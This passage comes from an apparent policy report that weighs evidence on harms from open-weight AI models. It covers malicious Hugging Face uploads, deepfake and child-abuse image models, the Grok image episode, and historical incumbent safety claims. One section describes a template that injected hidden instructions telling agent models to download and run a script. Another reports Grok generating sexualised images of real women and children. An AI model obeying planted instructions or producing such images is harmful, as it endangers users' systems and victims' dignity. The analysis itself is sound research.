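| Düzgün, November 2026 | 3,273,389 repositories | Malicious GGUF models | 5 | 1 in 654,678 |

The rate in the last row depends on which repositories are in the denominator. All five malicious models Düzgün found were GGUF files, and only 226,310 of the repositories he scanned contained GGUF files, according to Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*. The rate among those repositories is about 1 in 45,000. Düzgün was looking for particular tricks, so five is not the total number of malicious models on the site.

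### One scan, three totals

Protect AI's rate is almost 2,000 times the rate of real-world malware that Ali and Case found. The two scans covered different models a year apart, but most of the gap comes from what each scan counted. Ali and Case's data show this, because they also ran four existing scanners on 10,000 of the models in their scan.

At least one of the four flagged 565 of the 10,000, and a manual check confirmed eight as malicious. The other 557 flags, or 98.6%, were false alarms. If the scanners had flagged the same share of all 105,000 models, the spring's uploads would have yielded three very different headlines:

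- about 5,900 models flagged by scanners (565 ÷ 10,000 × 105,000)
- 41 confirmed as malicious
- 2 containing real-world malware.

The count of 41 is probably somewhat low. Ali and Case's method found five of the eight malicious models in the smaller set, and if it missed the same share elsewhere, the true total would be about 66. The figure for real-world malware is very uncertain because it is based on only two cases, and its 95% interval runs from about 1 in 14,500 models to 1 in 430,000.

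Scanners raise so many false alarms because they react to functions that attackers could use but that ordinary programs use too. The most common example is getattr, a Python function that fetches a named part of an object. Zhao and colleagues found more than 4,000 uses of it, none of them malicious. JFrog (2025) examined every model that Hugging Face marked "unsafe" after scanning for pickle and judged more than 96% of them harmless. JFrog had an interest in that result because it sells a competing scanner, but Ali and Case's figure of 98.6% makes it easy to believe.

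Protect AI openly says that it flags anything that can run code, whatever its purpose, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. That is a sensible policy for a bank deciding which files to allow on its computers, where a false alarm wastes a few minutes and a missed attack could cost millions. But it means the 51,700 figure counts models to check, and quoting it as a number of attacks is a misreading.

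Hugging Face's own labels differ almost as widely. *DITTO* collected them for 8,859 pickle files in popular repositories. Of these files, 2,998 (about a third) carried the label "caution" and 21 (about one in 400) carried the more serious label "unsafe".

Even among "confirmed malicious" models, many would hurt nobody. Many of Ali and Case's 41 models have no downloads and have names that identify them as scanner tests. Ali and Case also tried their method on a standard research collection of 84 malicious models, of which 23 ran without doing anything harmful, including 16 that only printed text.

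### Victims and downloads

Real attacks do occur, however. One of the two pieces of malware found in the spring scan was disguised as a version of Alibaba's Qwen2 model. Its description implied about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was 10 kilobytes and opened a reverse shell. People downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of the site's scanners detected it.

The best evidence of actual harm comes from a campaign the company Pluto Security uncovered in autumn 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, reports that the attacker used seven accounts and 31 repositories, with more than 32,000 downloads in total. Victims who allowed the model's own code to run got a hidden cryptocurrency miner on their servers, and some versions also gave the attacker remote control. The scanners missed this as well, because they checked for known malware and dangerous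 file formats, and the attacker used ordinary Python code.

Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main account had received about $5,000. That is roughly 16 cents a download, which suggests that most downloads did not lead to a profitable infection. Downloads are a poor measure of victims because one person can download a file many times and automated systems download files that nobody opens. Düzgün's title presents 2,428 downloads as "2400+ Victims", although he explains in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Some people downloaded the two models with the hidden Windows program before the attacker added the template with instructions for starting it.

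A low rate of malicious uploads doesn't necessarily mean a low risk for users, because the risk depends on what they download. It is much lower than the overall rate suggests for someone who downloads only well-known models from their developers' official pages, and higher for someone looking for an "uncensored" model from an unknown account. Düzgün's five models were all designed to lure the second kind of user.

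### Whose fault a malicious file is

The most popular repository in the Pluto Security case, with 28,412 downloads by 28 October, contained no model. It held a script under the name of a small test version of Qwen2. This weakens the use of such cases as evidence that open models are becoming too powerful, because the attack would have worked just as well with random weights.

Software engineers call this a supply-chain attack, because the victim trusts a component from someone else. Attackers also do this with ordinary code, including on npm and PyPI, the main sites for sharing JavaScript and Python packages. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) describes a campaign that spread malware disguised as video game cheats through 3,501 pages on Hugging Face and 1,559 repositories on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. The attackers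 seem to have used the two sites interchangeably.

Sharing models creates a risk that closed models avoid, because customers of a closed model never load its weights and so can't load a malicious copy. A full estimate of marginal risk should include this. But the people who create the risk are mostly strangers uploading fakes, and a rule that stopped Zhipu from publishing GLM-5.3 would not have stopped anyone from uploading a fake Qwen2. To remove the risk by restricting releases, a government would have to end all sharing of models, including small ones that nobody considers dangerous.

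It would also sacrifice a lot to address a problem that less drastic measures can partly solve. Safe formats remove the most common method of attack. Users can open unfamiliar models on a computer that holds nothing valuable. Scanning helps too, although no scanner is good enough to rely on alone. The four that Ali and Case compared caught between 29% and 93% of the 41 malicious models. Their own method takes about 12 seconds for a typical model, so a hub could run it alongside the others.

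Three of Düzgün's five models come closer to a danger that depends on what AI can do. Whenever the user typed "What is", the template added a hidden instruction for the model to download and run a script. This works only if the user has set the model up as an agent with permission to run commands, so such attacks will probably become more common as more people grant that permission. They still require very little ability from the model. The three models were small and only had to follow an instruction.

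### Models made to imitate one person

With abusive images, the harm comes from the model itself. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a University of Oxford study, searched Hugging Face and Civitai, a hub for image models, for model versions fine-tuned to depict an identifiable person. It found almost 35,000, most of them on Civitai. Together they had been downloaded just under 15 million times since November 2022. About 96% depicted women, from world-famous celebrities to people with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

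According to the study, 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer can be enough to make an abusive image model. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. These are saved in a small file that anyone with the base model can add to it.

The 35,000 are models that can imitate a real person, and some people may use them for jokes or fan art. The study bases its claim that many were meant for sexual images on the descriptions and tags that uploaders chose. It did not count the images that people made or the women they depicted, and several models may imitate the same celebrity.

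The models average about 430 downloads each. This figure could overstate the number of users and still understate the harm, because one download is enough to make any number of images. People who make a model to imitate a classmate or former partner also have good reason not to upload it to a public site, and the study describes its figures as "likely a fraction of the full story". The count therefore probably overrepresents celebrities and misses many private victims, whose lives such images may damage more.

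### Images of child abuse

The evidence on child abuse images goes back further. In 2023, Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff published the study that later passed all six steps of the 2024 checklist. They linked most of the generated images they found to Stable Diffusion. By then, the model's developer had removed much of the sexual material from the training data of a newer version, but many users kept the old one.

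The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material and has it taken down, has published counts since then. In October 2023 it reported that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged 2,978 to be illegal under British law. As with the scans of Hugging Face, the confirmed number was much smaller than the number someone might report.

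The IWF reported 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse for 2025, compared with 13 for 2024. The increase of more than 26,000% mainly reflects how small the 2024 number was, since the technology could barely make a convincing video that year. The absolute figure is the useful one, and it is serious in itself. It counts only the videos analysts found, so it depends on where they looked and how much time they had.

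These totals do not separate open models from closed ones, and an image seldom shows which model made it. The evidence linking the images and videos to open models comes from what offenders tell each other and share. The IWF has found forum users sharing instructions for running open models offline and sharing models fine-tuned on images of particular abused children. In one case, offenders could download a model for making new images of a girl whom police had rescued years earlier and who is now an adult. For the videos, IWF analysts reported that offenders had fine-tuned freely available models on recordings of real abuse.

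### Why the link to open weights is stronger here

In a 2024 review, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be considerable for sexual images of real people, and the later evidence supports their judgment. That evidence also documents more of the steps between a model's release and harm to a victim than any available evidence on biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The first part of that path is fine-tuning. To make a model of one particular woman or child, a person must be able to change the weights or find a company willing to do it for them. No respectable company would fine-tune a model on recordings of child abuse.

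The second is that offenders generate the images on their own computers, where no company can refuse a request or report them to the police. Unlike the largest language models, these image models are small enough to run on an ordinary gaming computer.

When a woman finds fake sexual images of herself, the harm is observed directly rather than estimated with a model or inferred from a test. The people responsible have sometimes left behind the fine-tuned file, which is much better evidence of the tool they used than anything investigators have had after a cyberattack. For this kind of harm, the first, second and fourth steps of the 2024 checklist rest on observation.

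The abuse depends on image and video models, mostly fairly old or small ones, so it provides almost no evidence about whether a language model such as GLM-5.3 is safe to publish. A policymaker who hears that open models have "already caused serious harm" should ask which models the speaker means. The evidence also doesn't show how much of the abuse would have happened without open weights. In some cases people would have used other tools, and in early 2026 it became clear how much a closed service could contribute to the abuse.

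### What happened with Grok

Grok is an AI system made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In the last days of 2025, users found they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to undress her or put her in a bikini. Grok posted the result publicly, often under the woman's own picture. The image generator was a closed model on xAI's servers, and the company could see every request.

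The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. It based this on a sample of 20,000 out of some 4.6 million images. That sample is easily large enough to estimate the overall total. The figure for children would be based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low.

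The definition of "sexualised" is a bigger source of uncertainty. The group counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, and it did not establish which images showed real people who had not agreed, so three million is not the number of victims. But even if only one image in ten altered a photograph of a real woman without her consent, that would be 300,000 images in less than two weeks.

The Grok case shows that large-scale abuse does not require open weights, contrary to the simplest argument against open image models. Grok's users only had to type a sentence, and needed no fine-tuning, powerful computer or technical knowledge. In that respect, the closed service made abuse easier than any model on Civitai did, and Grok's public replies showed the images directly to an audience that included the victim.

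Nobody can say whether Grok or the open models produced more abuse that winter. Researchers could count Grok's images because they appeared in public on one website, but most images from open models stay on private computers or in closed groups. Grok's three million images can't be directly compared with the open models' 15 million downloads. Much of what Grok posted was also less explicit than what people can make with a fine-tuned open model.

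The main remaining difference is that there was one company to investigate, and it could change the service for all its users at once. Nobody could do that with the version of Stable Diffusion that offenders were still using years after its successor came out. On 9 January X began allowing only paying subscribers to generate images in replies, and five days later it said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing. But X acted only after an international outcry, with Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, already investigating, and reporters continued to find requests that got through.

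Grok also complicates the choice of baseline. When a careless closed company accepts requests for fake sexual images, open models look less harmful by comparison, even though they haven't changed. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people want a fake sexual image of someone they know, and that 800 of them manage to make one if open models are available. If closed services refuse nearly all such requests, perhaps 100 would manage it without open models, so open models add 700. If one popular closed service accepts them, perhaps 600 would manage it without open models, so open models add only 200.

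For this reason, an estimate for open image models should use two baselines: closed services as companies actually run them, and closed services as they would be if they enforced their own rules. In the example, these give estimates of 200 and 700. The first is the better guide to the immediate effect of restricting open models, when many of the people stopped could turn to the closed service that doesn't enforce its rules. The second becomes the better guide once a regulator has made that service block the requests.

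Companies with closed models that cite abusive images as a reason to restrict open weights should have to show that their own products refuse requests for such images. That may be easy for most of them, but it would not have been for xAI in January 2026, when Grok was accepting these requests. Sexual images remain the best-documented harm from open models, but a closed model has an advantage here only if the company uses its control over the model to refuse such requests.

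## What past security claims by established firms turned out to be worth

Telephone companies, dentists and chemical makers have all warned that a product would harm the public unless it was restricted, and all stood to gain from the restriction. Established firms, which economists call incumbents, often know a technology's dangers better than anyone else, but they may also profit from exaggerating them.

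False, self-interested and pretextual are three separate accusations, though people who distrust such a warning tend to treat them as one. A warning is false if the harm does not occur or is far smaller than claimed, self-interested if the claimant gains from being believed, and a pretext if the claimant cites the harm but is really acting for another reason. An honest engineer can give a false warning. A warning that makes a company money can still be true, and so can a pretext, if a firm that cares only about its sales happens to cite a real danger.

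### AT&T and the devices of other companies

For most of the twentieth century, AT&T ran most of the American telephone network and supplied the telephones connected to it. Its terms of service barred customers from attaching anyone else's equipment to the network, and it could cut off service to those who did. The rule protected a profitable business. The telephone companies later told a court that they priced some equipment above cost and used the surplus to keep home service cheap.

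The rule barred the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. More than 125,000 had gone into use. In 1948 its maker complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone service. According to the website History of Computer Communications, AT&T argued that the cup distorted speech, and that anyone in the country might get a bad call from someone using it. The FCC sided with AT&T seven years later.

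An appeals court overturned the FCC's decision. Judge Bazelon (1956), in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America*, wrote that the FCC had made no findings to support its claim of injury to the telephone system. The only physical damage the telephone companies alleged was that the clumsy cup would leave more telephones off the hook, which the FCC itself had dismissed as "largely conjectural". The cup did make the speaker's voice up to 13 decibels quieter and somewhat distorted for the person at the other end, but so, to much the same degree, did a cupped hand, which the companies did not object to. Bazelon also noted that the companies offered switches for keeping noise off the line, which competed with the cup.

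The FCC then told AT&T to allow any device that did no harm, but AT&T's revised rules still shut out the Carterfone, a cradle that linked a telephone to a two-way radio. Its inventor, Thomas Carter, had sold about 3,500 by 1966. History of Computer Communications recounts that the telephone companies told him the device could harm the service and threatened to disconnect his customers. The economic historian Peter Temin writes that this time a senior FCC official, Bernard Strassburg, made AT&T explain exactly how the device would damage the network.

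*Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (Johnson, 1968) set out the FCC's finding that the Carterfone did not adversely affect the telephone system. The FCC found AT&T's rule against connecting outside devices unreasonable because it banned harmless devices along with harmful ones, and discriminatory because AT&T approved its own connecting equipment. AT&T had also argued that it needed control of every part of the system to keep it working. Johnson replied that nobody needs a single supplier for the parts of a space probe. Telephone companies could still ban devices that caused actual harm and set reasonable technical standards.

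These standards mattered because AT&T's general concern was partly valid. In 1970 a National Academy of Sciences panel concluded that uncontrolled connections could endanger telephone workers and disrupt the network, for example through dangerous voltages. The FCC had assumed that Phonemate's answering machine could do no harm because it ran on four batteries, but History of Computer Communications' *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE* reports that a design error meant it could. Phonemate and AT&T agreed to build a protective circuit into every machine.

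AT&T's solution was to require customers to connect outside equipment through a protective device that only the telephone companies supplied. Critics told the FCC that this requirement once again assumed harm in advance, but the agency let it stand without a formal investigation. By July 1978 more than 1.1 million of these devices were in use.

State regulators, who worried that lost equipment revenue would raise local telephone bills, then looked for evidence that outside equipment was causing trouble. In 1973 they studied 1,523 cases of equipment problems and announced that outside equipment had clearly harmed service quality. Five weeks later the FCC reviewed the same data and found no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own. The regulators had counted faults without a proper baseline, and people still make this mistake when they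 count cyberattacks after a model's release.

In 1975 the FCC adopted a remedy that fitted the actual danger. Manufacturers could register a type of equipment by showing that it met technical specifications, and customers could then plug it straight in. The procedures and specifications filled 112 pages. The rules also covered the telephone companies' equipment, but exempted almost everything those companies already used.

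The companies and several states sued. They lost in the Fourth Circuit in *North Carolina Utilities Commission et al., Petitioners, v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977), and the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal later that year, nearly 29 years after the Hush-A-Phone complaint. One judge dissented because the FCC had not properly examined the effect on household bills, which state regulators had estimated at $360 million to $740 million a year by 1980. That was a respectable argument for limiting competition, but it concerned who should pay for the network, not damage to it.

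Americans went on to connect answering machines, fax machines and modems of every make, and the network kept working. This shows that AT&T did not need its ban. The network may still have needed some protection, since the machines had to meet the new standards, and AT&T may not have been lying. Johnson accepted that the companies may not have known the Carterfone was harmless, but thought this irrelevant because they had banned it without regard to its effect.

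The comparison with open weights has an important limit, because nobody can disconnect a downloaded model. A telephone company that discovered a faulty answering machine could disconnect it, so the FCC could wait for evidence of actual or probable harm, which is how the Supreme Court of California later read the Carterfone decision.

### Manufacturers and independent repair

Many makers of phones, appliances and other goods refuse to supply parts, manuals or diagnostic software to customers and independent repair shops. They say that amateurs could injure themselves, leave a device dangerous or expose the owner's data. They also gain from the restrictions, because customers must either pay the maker's repair network or buy a new product. After Apple cut the price of an iPhone battery replacement from $79 to $29 in 2018, its chief executive told investors that the cheaper replacements were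 one reason iPhone sales had fallen short of expectations.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, asked manufacturers for data on injuries from independent repairs. According to the FTC's *Nixing the Fix* (2021), they supplied one case, a phone that overheated on an aeroplane in 2011, probably because someone had left a screw in the battery compartment during an unauthorised repair. Microsoft separately mentioned at least 12 serious overheating incidents involving substandard power supplies. Neither figure is a rate or comes with a comparison. New phones can overheat too, and Samsung had to recall the Galaxy Note 7 for this reason in 2016.

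On cybersecurity, the FTC received no empirical evidence that independent repair shops were more or less likely than authorised ones to misuse customers' data. It found "scant evidence" for the manufacturers' reasons for restricting repair.

A lack of evidence in a public consultation can mean that nobody has looked. The FTC based its findings mainly on what people chose to send in, and two of its commissioners objected that it had not analysed manufacturers' intellectual property rights, which might justify some restrictions. But missing evidence gives more reason to doubt a claim when the claimant should have the data. Appliance makers told the FTC that they track repairs in their own networks, so they could at least have shown how often authorised repairs go wrong.

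The established firms' opponents also overreached. A trade group for independent servicers of medical equipment told the FTC that their work posed no significant safety problem, citing a US Food and Drug Administration review of 4,301 reports about devices that outsiders had allegedly serviced. Only three reports contained enough information to conclude that servicing had caused or contributed to a death. Most of the others contained too little information to settle the matter either way, and the FDA concluded that the evidence could not show whether a widespread problem existed.

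The FTC also pointed out that some of the restrictions probably make repairs more dangerous. A common type of battery cell, the 18650, comes in six chemistries that look the same from outside, and fitting the wrong one can start a fire. A label would reduce the risk at little cost. Manufacturers could also make batteries easier to remove and put warnings in manuals available to everyone. Independent garages repair cars every day, even though cars contain petrol, battery acid and hundreds of moving parts.

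Several states, including New York and California, have since required electronics makers to supply parts and manuals. These laws let someone make the comparison the FTC lacked by counting the fires and data thefts that follow each kind of repair.

### North Carolina's dentists

Around 2003, kiosks and salons in North Carolina began whitening teeth for much less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the state's dental board. Practising dentists held six of the board's eight seats, and many of its members earned money from whitening teeth. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering 29 providers and manufacturers to stop, although it had no power to issue such orders. It also urged shopping centres not to rent space to the providers. Many of the businesses closed.

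The FTC brought a case against the North Carolina Board of Dental Examiners in the FTC's own administrative court. The board argued in its defense that teeth whitening by non-dentists endangered the public. Commissioner Rosch reviewed the board's evidence in 2011 in *In the Matter of The North Carolina Board of Dental Examiners*.

The state dental board had four reports of injury from teeth whitening. Nobody had investigated or medically documented two of them. In the third, a dentist found that the patient's bone loss and infection were unrelated to the whitening. The fourth was somewhat more convincing, but the injuries did not seem to be permanent, and an earlier condition might have caused them. Rosch compared the four reports with more than a million uses of such products over twenty years. The comparison is imprecise because the reports went to one state's board and he did not say how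 many of the uses took place there. Many people with sore gums would also never think to report them to a dental board. But the board's own expert knew of no scientific evidence that the treatment had injured anyone.

The timing of the board's letters weakened its safety claim more than the numbers did. The board sent its first letter in January 2006 but didn't receive a complaint of an injury until February 2008. From 2007 it sent letters in response to complaints without investigating them. Almost all the complaints came from dentists, and they often mentioned low prices but rarely harm to patients. Rosch wrote that, with two possible exceptions, "even the pretext" of a specific safety concern was missing when the board acted. The board seems to have made the safety argument mostly afterwards, when it needed a defence.

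In *N.C. State Bd. of Dental Exam'rs v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board was not immune from competition law, as *Opinion analysis* (Fraser, 2015) explains. People sometimes cite the case as proof that the safety claim was false, but the justices did not decide that question, although they noted that few complaints had warned of harm. Even Rosch needed only to find that the law did not recognise public safety as an excuse for excluding competitors, and he assessed the evidence in case it did. A company can lose a competition case even when the danger it cites is real, so a policymaker who cites a judgment should check what the judges decided.

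The FTC's order stopped the board from commanding businesses to close, but the board could still take them to state court, where it would have to prove its case.

### Encryption in the 1990s

In the best-known dispute about releasing dangerous software, the warnings came from American intelligence and police agencies rather than established firms. The agencies said strong encryption would let foreign governments, terrorists and criminals hide their communications. They had no product to protect, but they stood to lose access to a great deal of information. Software companies had a commercial interest in openness because they wanted to sell encryption abroad.

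The government treated strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. Companies could easily get permission to export mass-market software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At its speed of about 90 billion keys a second, it could have tried every 40-bit key in 12 seconds.

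Congress had asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study the policy. In its 1996 report, *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*, the council's committee accepted that encryption would make police and intelligence work harder. It still concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages, partly because encryption also protects banks, businesses and government systems from criminals and spies. The committee recommended relaxing the export controls gradually without abolishing them, and making 56-bit products easy to export. It also opposed any ban on encryption within the United States.

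The committee's handling of secret evidence may be its most useful legacy. Officials had often implied that the public would support the controls if it knew what they knew. Thirteen members obtained security clearances, received classified briefings, and then reported that people could debate the policy reasonably without the secret material. This deprived officials of an argument that no outsider could answer, though it didn't show that the secret material was worthless.

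In January 2000 the US government allowed companies to export consumer products with encryption keys of any length after a technical review. For the next decade, domestic police statistics gave little support to the warnings. US courts began publishing figures on encrypted wiretaps in 2001, but the report for 2012 was the first to include cases in which encryption kept officials from reading what they intercepted, and it listed four. By 2019 there were hundreds of such cases, after popular messaging apps had made strong encryption the default.

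It would not be quite fair to call the warning false, as someone judging it in 2005 would have, or right, as someone might have in 2019. Wiretaps in the United States are weak evidence about foreign intelligence, which was the main purpose of the export controls, and the agencies do not publish what they failed to read abroad. Strong encryption was also available from foreign programmers, so much of the loss would probably have happened under the old rules too. No sudden disaster followed the relaxation, and online commerce could be better protected, but it remains unclear how much intelligence the country lost and how much of that loss the controls could have prevented.

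The export controls did cause one kind of measurable damage. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the weak encryption keys that companies had built in to comply. The controls were meant to keep strong encryption from foreigners, but they were still putting Americans at risk fifteen years after the government had largely dropped them.

### DuPont, cigarettes and the demand for more proof

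DuPont was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont resisted regulation for years, saying the theory lacked proof. But it also promised to stop production if reliable evidence showed a threat to health.

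In 1986 DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs. By then it stood to gain from them, because limits on every producer would create a market for more expensive substitutes that DuPont was well placed to make. Historians disagree about how much this influenced the company. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) stresses the commercial advantage, while *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (Parson, 2003) gives it less weight.

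The claim was true whatever the company's motive. In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over one Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. In 1987, an American research aircraft flew into the ozone hole and found that a chlorine compound produced by the breakdown of CFCs rose sharply where ozone fell. That September, governments agreed to cut CFC production, and they later agreed to end it almost completely. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that the ozone layer would recover to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica and by about 2040 across most of the world. A policymaker who had rejected the limits because DuPont would profit from them would have made a serious mistake.

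DuPont also shows how hard it can be to tell caution from delay. On 4 March 1988, its chairman wrote to three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. Later that month, after a NASA-organised scientific panel reported that ozone was declining well beyond Antarctica, the company announced that it would stop making them. DuPont took 14 years to be convinced, but it had said what evidence would convince it and kept its promise to act on it.

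American cigarette companies made a similar promise and broke it. In January 1954, soon after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, they told readers of more than 400 newspapers that they accepted an interest in people's health as a basic responsibility, and offered to fund research. They then spent decades insisting that nobody had proved the link. One of the companies, Brown & Williamson, described the strategy in a 1969 memo as "Doubt is our product". In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the companies had knowingly deceived the public about the dangers. The memo and the ruling are strong evidence that the companies' demand for better science was a pretext.

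In the 1990s Philip Morris tried to change the rules of evidence themselves. Ong and Glantz (2001), in *Constructing "Sound Science" and "Good Epidemiology"*, used the company's internal documents to show that it had promoted standards under which regulators would disregard any relative risk of 2 or less. A relative risk of 2 means that exposed people get the disease twice as often as others. If the exposure is the cause, it accounts for this share of the cases among exposed people:

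share = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

At a relative risk of 2, half of the cases among exposed people are attributable to the exposure. The US Environmental Protection Agency had estimated a relative risk of about 1.19 for lung cancer among non-smokers living with smokers, which makes the share about 16%. Because so many people were exposed, the agency attributed about 3,000 deaths a year to secondhand smoke. None of those deaths would have counted under the proposed standard.

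Small relative risks do deserve caution, because bias can produce them, so the standard sounded like normal scientific practice. The fault was in choosing a cut-off that excluded the evidence against the company's product. An AI developer could do the same. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, the pooled estimate was that AI made success 1.42 times as likely, and a developer who counted only a doubling could dismiss that result no matter how many people took part.

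### OpenAI and GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to produce fake news, impersonate others, or automate abuse and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

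OpenAI had little evidence of harm at first and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. Many researchers accused it of seeking publicity, and the decision did bring it publicity. It was also about to create a profit-making arm, though it did not yet sell access to its models. Delaying its release did not stop competitors from publishing their models. In August two graduate students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a copy of the full-sized model, which they said anyone could reproduce for about $50,000 of computing.

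OpenAI used the delay to test whether its fears were justified. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that researchers at outside universities found that many readers considered the model's text credible and that extremists could fine-tune it to write propaganda. But OpenAI's monitoring found only discussion of misuse in public forums, not actual cases. When it published the full model, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

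OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 now has a reputation as a false alarm. It does seem to have been wrong about that model, although nobody could monitor what people did with their copies. The misuse it warned of came later, as the technology improved. By May 2025, NewsGuard had counted more than 1,200 news websites that consisted largely of AI-written text with little human supervision. Far better models than GPT-2 wrote most of that material, so the count is almost no evidence of whether holding back GPT-2 for nine months was worthwhile.

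To show that a claim was a pretext, a critic needs signs of what the claimant believed at the time or conduct that the stated reason cannot explain, and a failed forecast is neither. The cigarette companies' memos are an example of the first, and the dental board's letters, sent two years before it heard of an injury, are an example of the second. OpenAI's conduct fitted its stated reason fairly well. It let outsiders test the model, published results that weakened its case and ended the restriction when the harm did not appear. It may also have enjoyed the publicity, but that would not show its worry was insincere.

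### The marks of a weak claim

The table compares the six cases in which someone wanted a restriction. The cigarette companies are missing because they wanted to prevent one.

| Claim | Recorded harm | Breadth of the restriction | Outside testing | Who or what was exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T on outside devices | No damage to the network from the Hush-A-Phone or Carterfone | All outside devices, harmless or not | AT&T banned devices without regard to their effect | AT&T's own devices |
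| Manufacturers on repair | One phone fault, 12 overheating incidents | Parts, manuals and software for many products | FTC asked for injury data and got almost none | Manufacturers' repair networks |
| Dentists on whitening | Four doubtful reports | Everyone except dentists | Board often did not investigate | Dentists |
| US agencies on encryption | Largely secret | Exports of nearly all strong encryption | Cleared committee members saw secret evidence | Use within the United States |
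| DuPont on CFCs | Measured loss of ozone | Named chemicals | Government and university scientists | At first, some of the planned substitutes |
| OpenAI on GPT-2 | None | One model, for nine months | Several universities | OpenAI itself |

The claims of AT&T, the manufacturers and the dentists all show the same four signs of weakness: little or no recorded harm, a restriction much broader than the danger, no proper outside testing, and an exemption for the claimant. Some of these signs are more useful than others for identifying a weak claim.

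Exempting the claimant's own product from a restriction is a reason for suspicion, but it seldom settles whether the claim is true. The 1987 ozone agreement left out some of the chemicals DuPont hoped to sell as substitutes, for the sound reason that they did much less damage to the ozone layer. The test is whether the claimant can show that its own product is safer. AT&T never showed that for its connecting equipment, and the dentists had no evidence that whitening was safer when they did it.

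A lack of recorded harm means most when a product has already been widely used. More than 125,000 Hush-A-Phones were in use, so any damage to the network should have shown up. GPT-2 had no track record in February 2019 because nobody outside OpenAI had used the full version. Warnings about new models will often come this early, and requiring recorded harm before taking them seriously would mean ignoring them until it was too late to withhold the weights.

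The danger behind an overly broad restriction can still be real. Outside equipment could damage the telephone network, and encryption did make some wiretaps useless. In both disputes it was better to accept the true part of the claim and narrow the rule, as the FCC did by requiring outside equipment to be registered.

Refusing to let outsiders test a security claim is probably the most telling sign that the claim is weak, because the company making it chooses whether to allow testing and usually gains by showing good evidence. Some evidence about weapons or unpatched software flaws is too dangerous to publish, but the encryption committee had members with security clearances examine it. The case for refusing is even weaker with open models, because anyone can download the weights and repeat a test. Epoch AI ran its own version of such a test when it had GLM-5.3 attack current versions of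 Firefox.

### Why these cases give no base rate

Three of the six claims were weak, and only DuPont's was clearly right. These examples cannot show that incumbents' warnings are usually wrong, because people remember such cases for how they turned out.

Suppose established firms make 100 security claims, 60 sound and 40 unsound. Unsound claims lead to lawsuits and critical books, so half of them, 20, become famous. Sound claims mostly turn into routine regulations, so only five become famous. A reader of the famous cases would find that 20 out of 25, or 80%, were unsound, when the true figure for all claims was 40%. These numbers are invented, and others could make the distortion larger or smaller.

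The cases here are an even narrower selection, and all are mainly American. The FTC, which supplied two of the three weak claims, looks for restrictions that harm competition, so it mostly sees warnings that already look suspicious. A warning that leads to a successful rule also tends to leave little evidence in its favour. If a gas company persuades a city to let only trained fitters connect boilers, nobody can point to any explosions the rule prevented.

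The marks in the table have a related weakness, since it is easy to find features that separate good claims from bad once it is known which claims held up. The marks are reasonable grounds for asking a claimant for more evidence, but nobody has tested how well they predict which claims will fail.

Researchers could estimate how often incumbents' security claims prove correct by choosing the claims before looking at the results. They might take every safety or security objection that incumbents filed with one regulator over ten years, record the predicted outcomes, and then check what happened where the regulator overruled the objection. They would learn less from the objections the regulator accepted, because they couldn't observe what would have happened without the restriction.

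## Weighing evidence from companies that gain from the outcome

Nobody knows how often incumbents' warnings prove right, so a policymaker has to judge each one on its own evidence. In the dispute over open weights, much of that evidence comes from people with money at stake, because the companies that know the models best either sell them or sell products or services to those who run them.

### Who gains from what

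Anthropic and OpenAI earn their money mainly by selling access to closed models. Their customers can switch to a free model, or use that option to ask for a lower price. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public that July, so they needed to show investors that they could make money. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). OpenAI's interests are more mixed, because it also publishes open weights.

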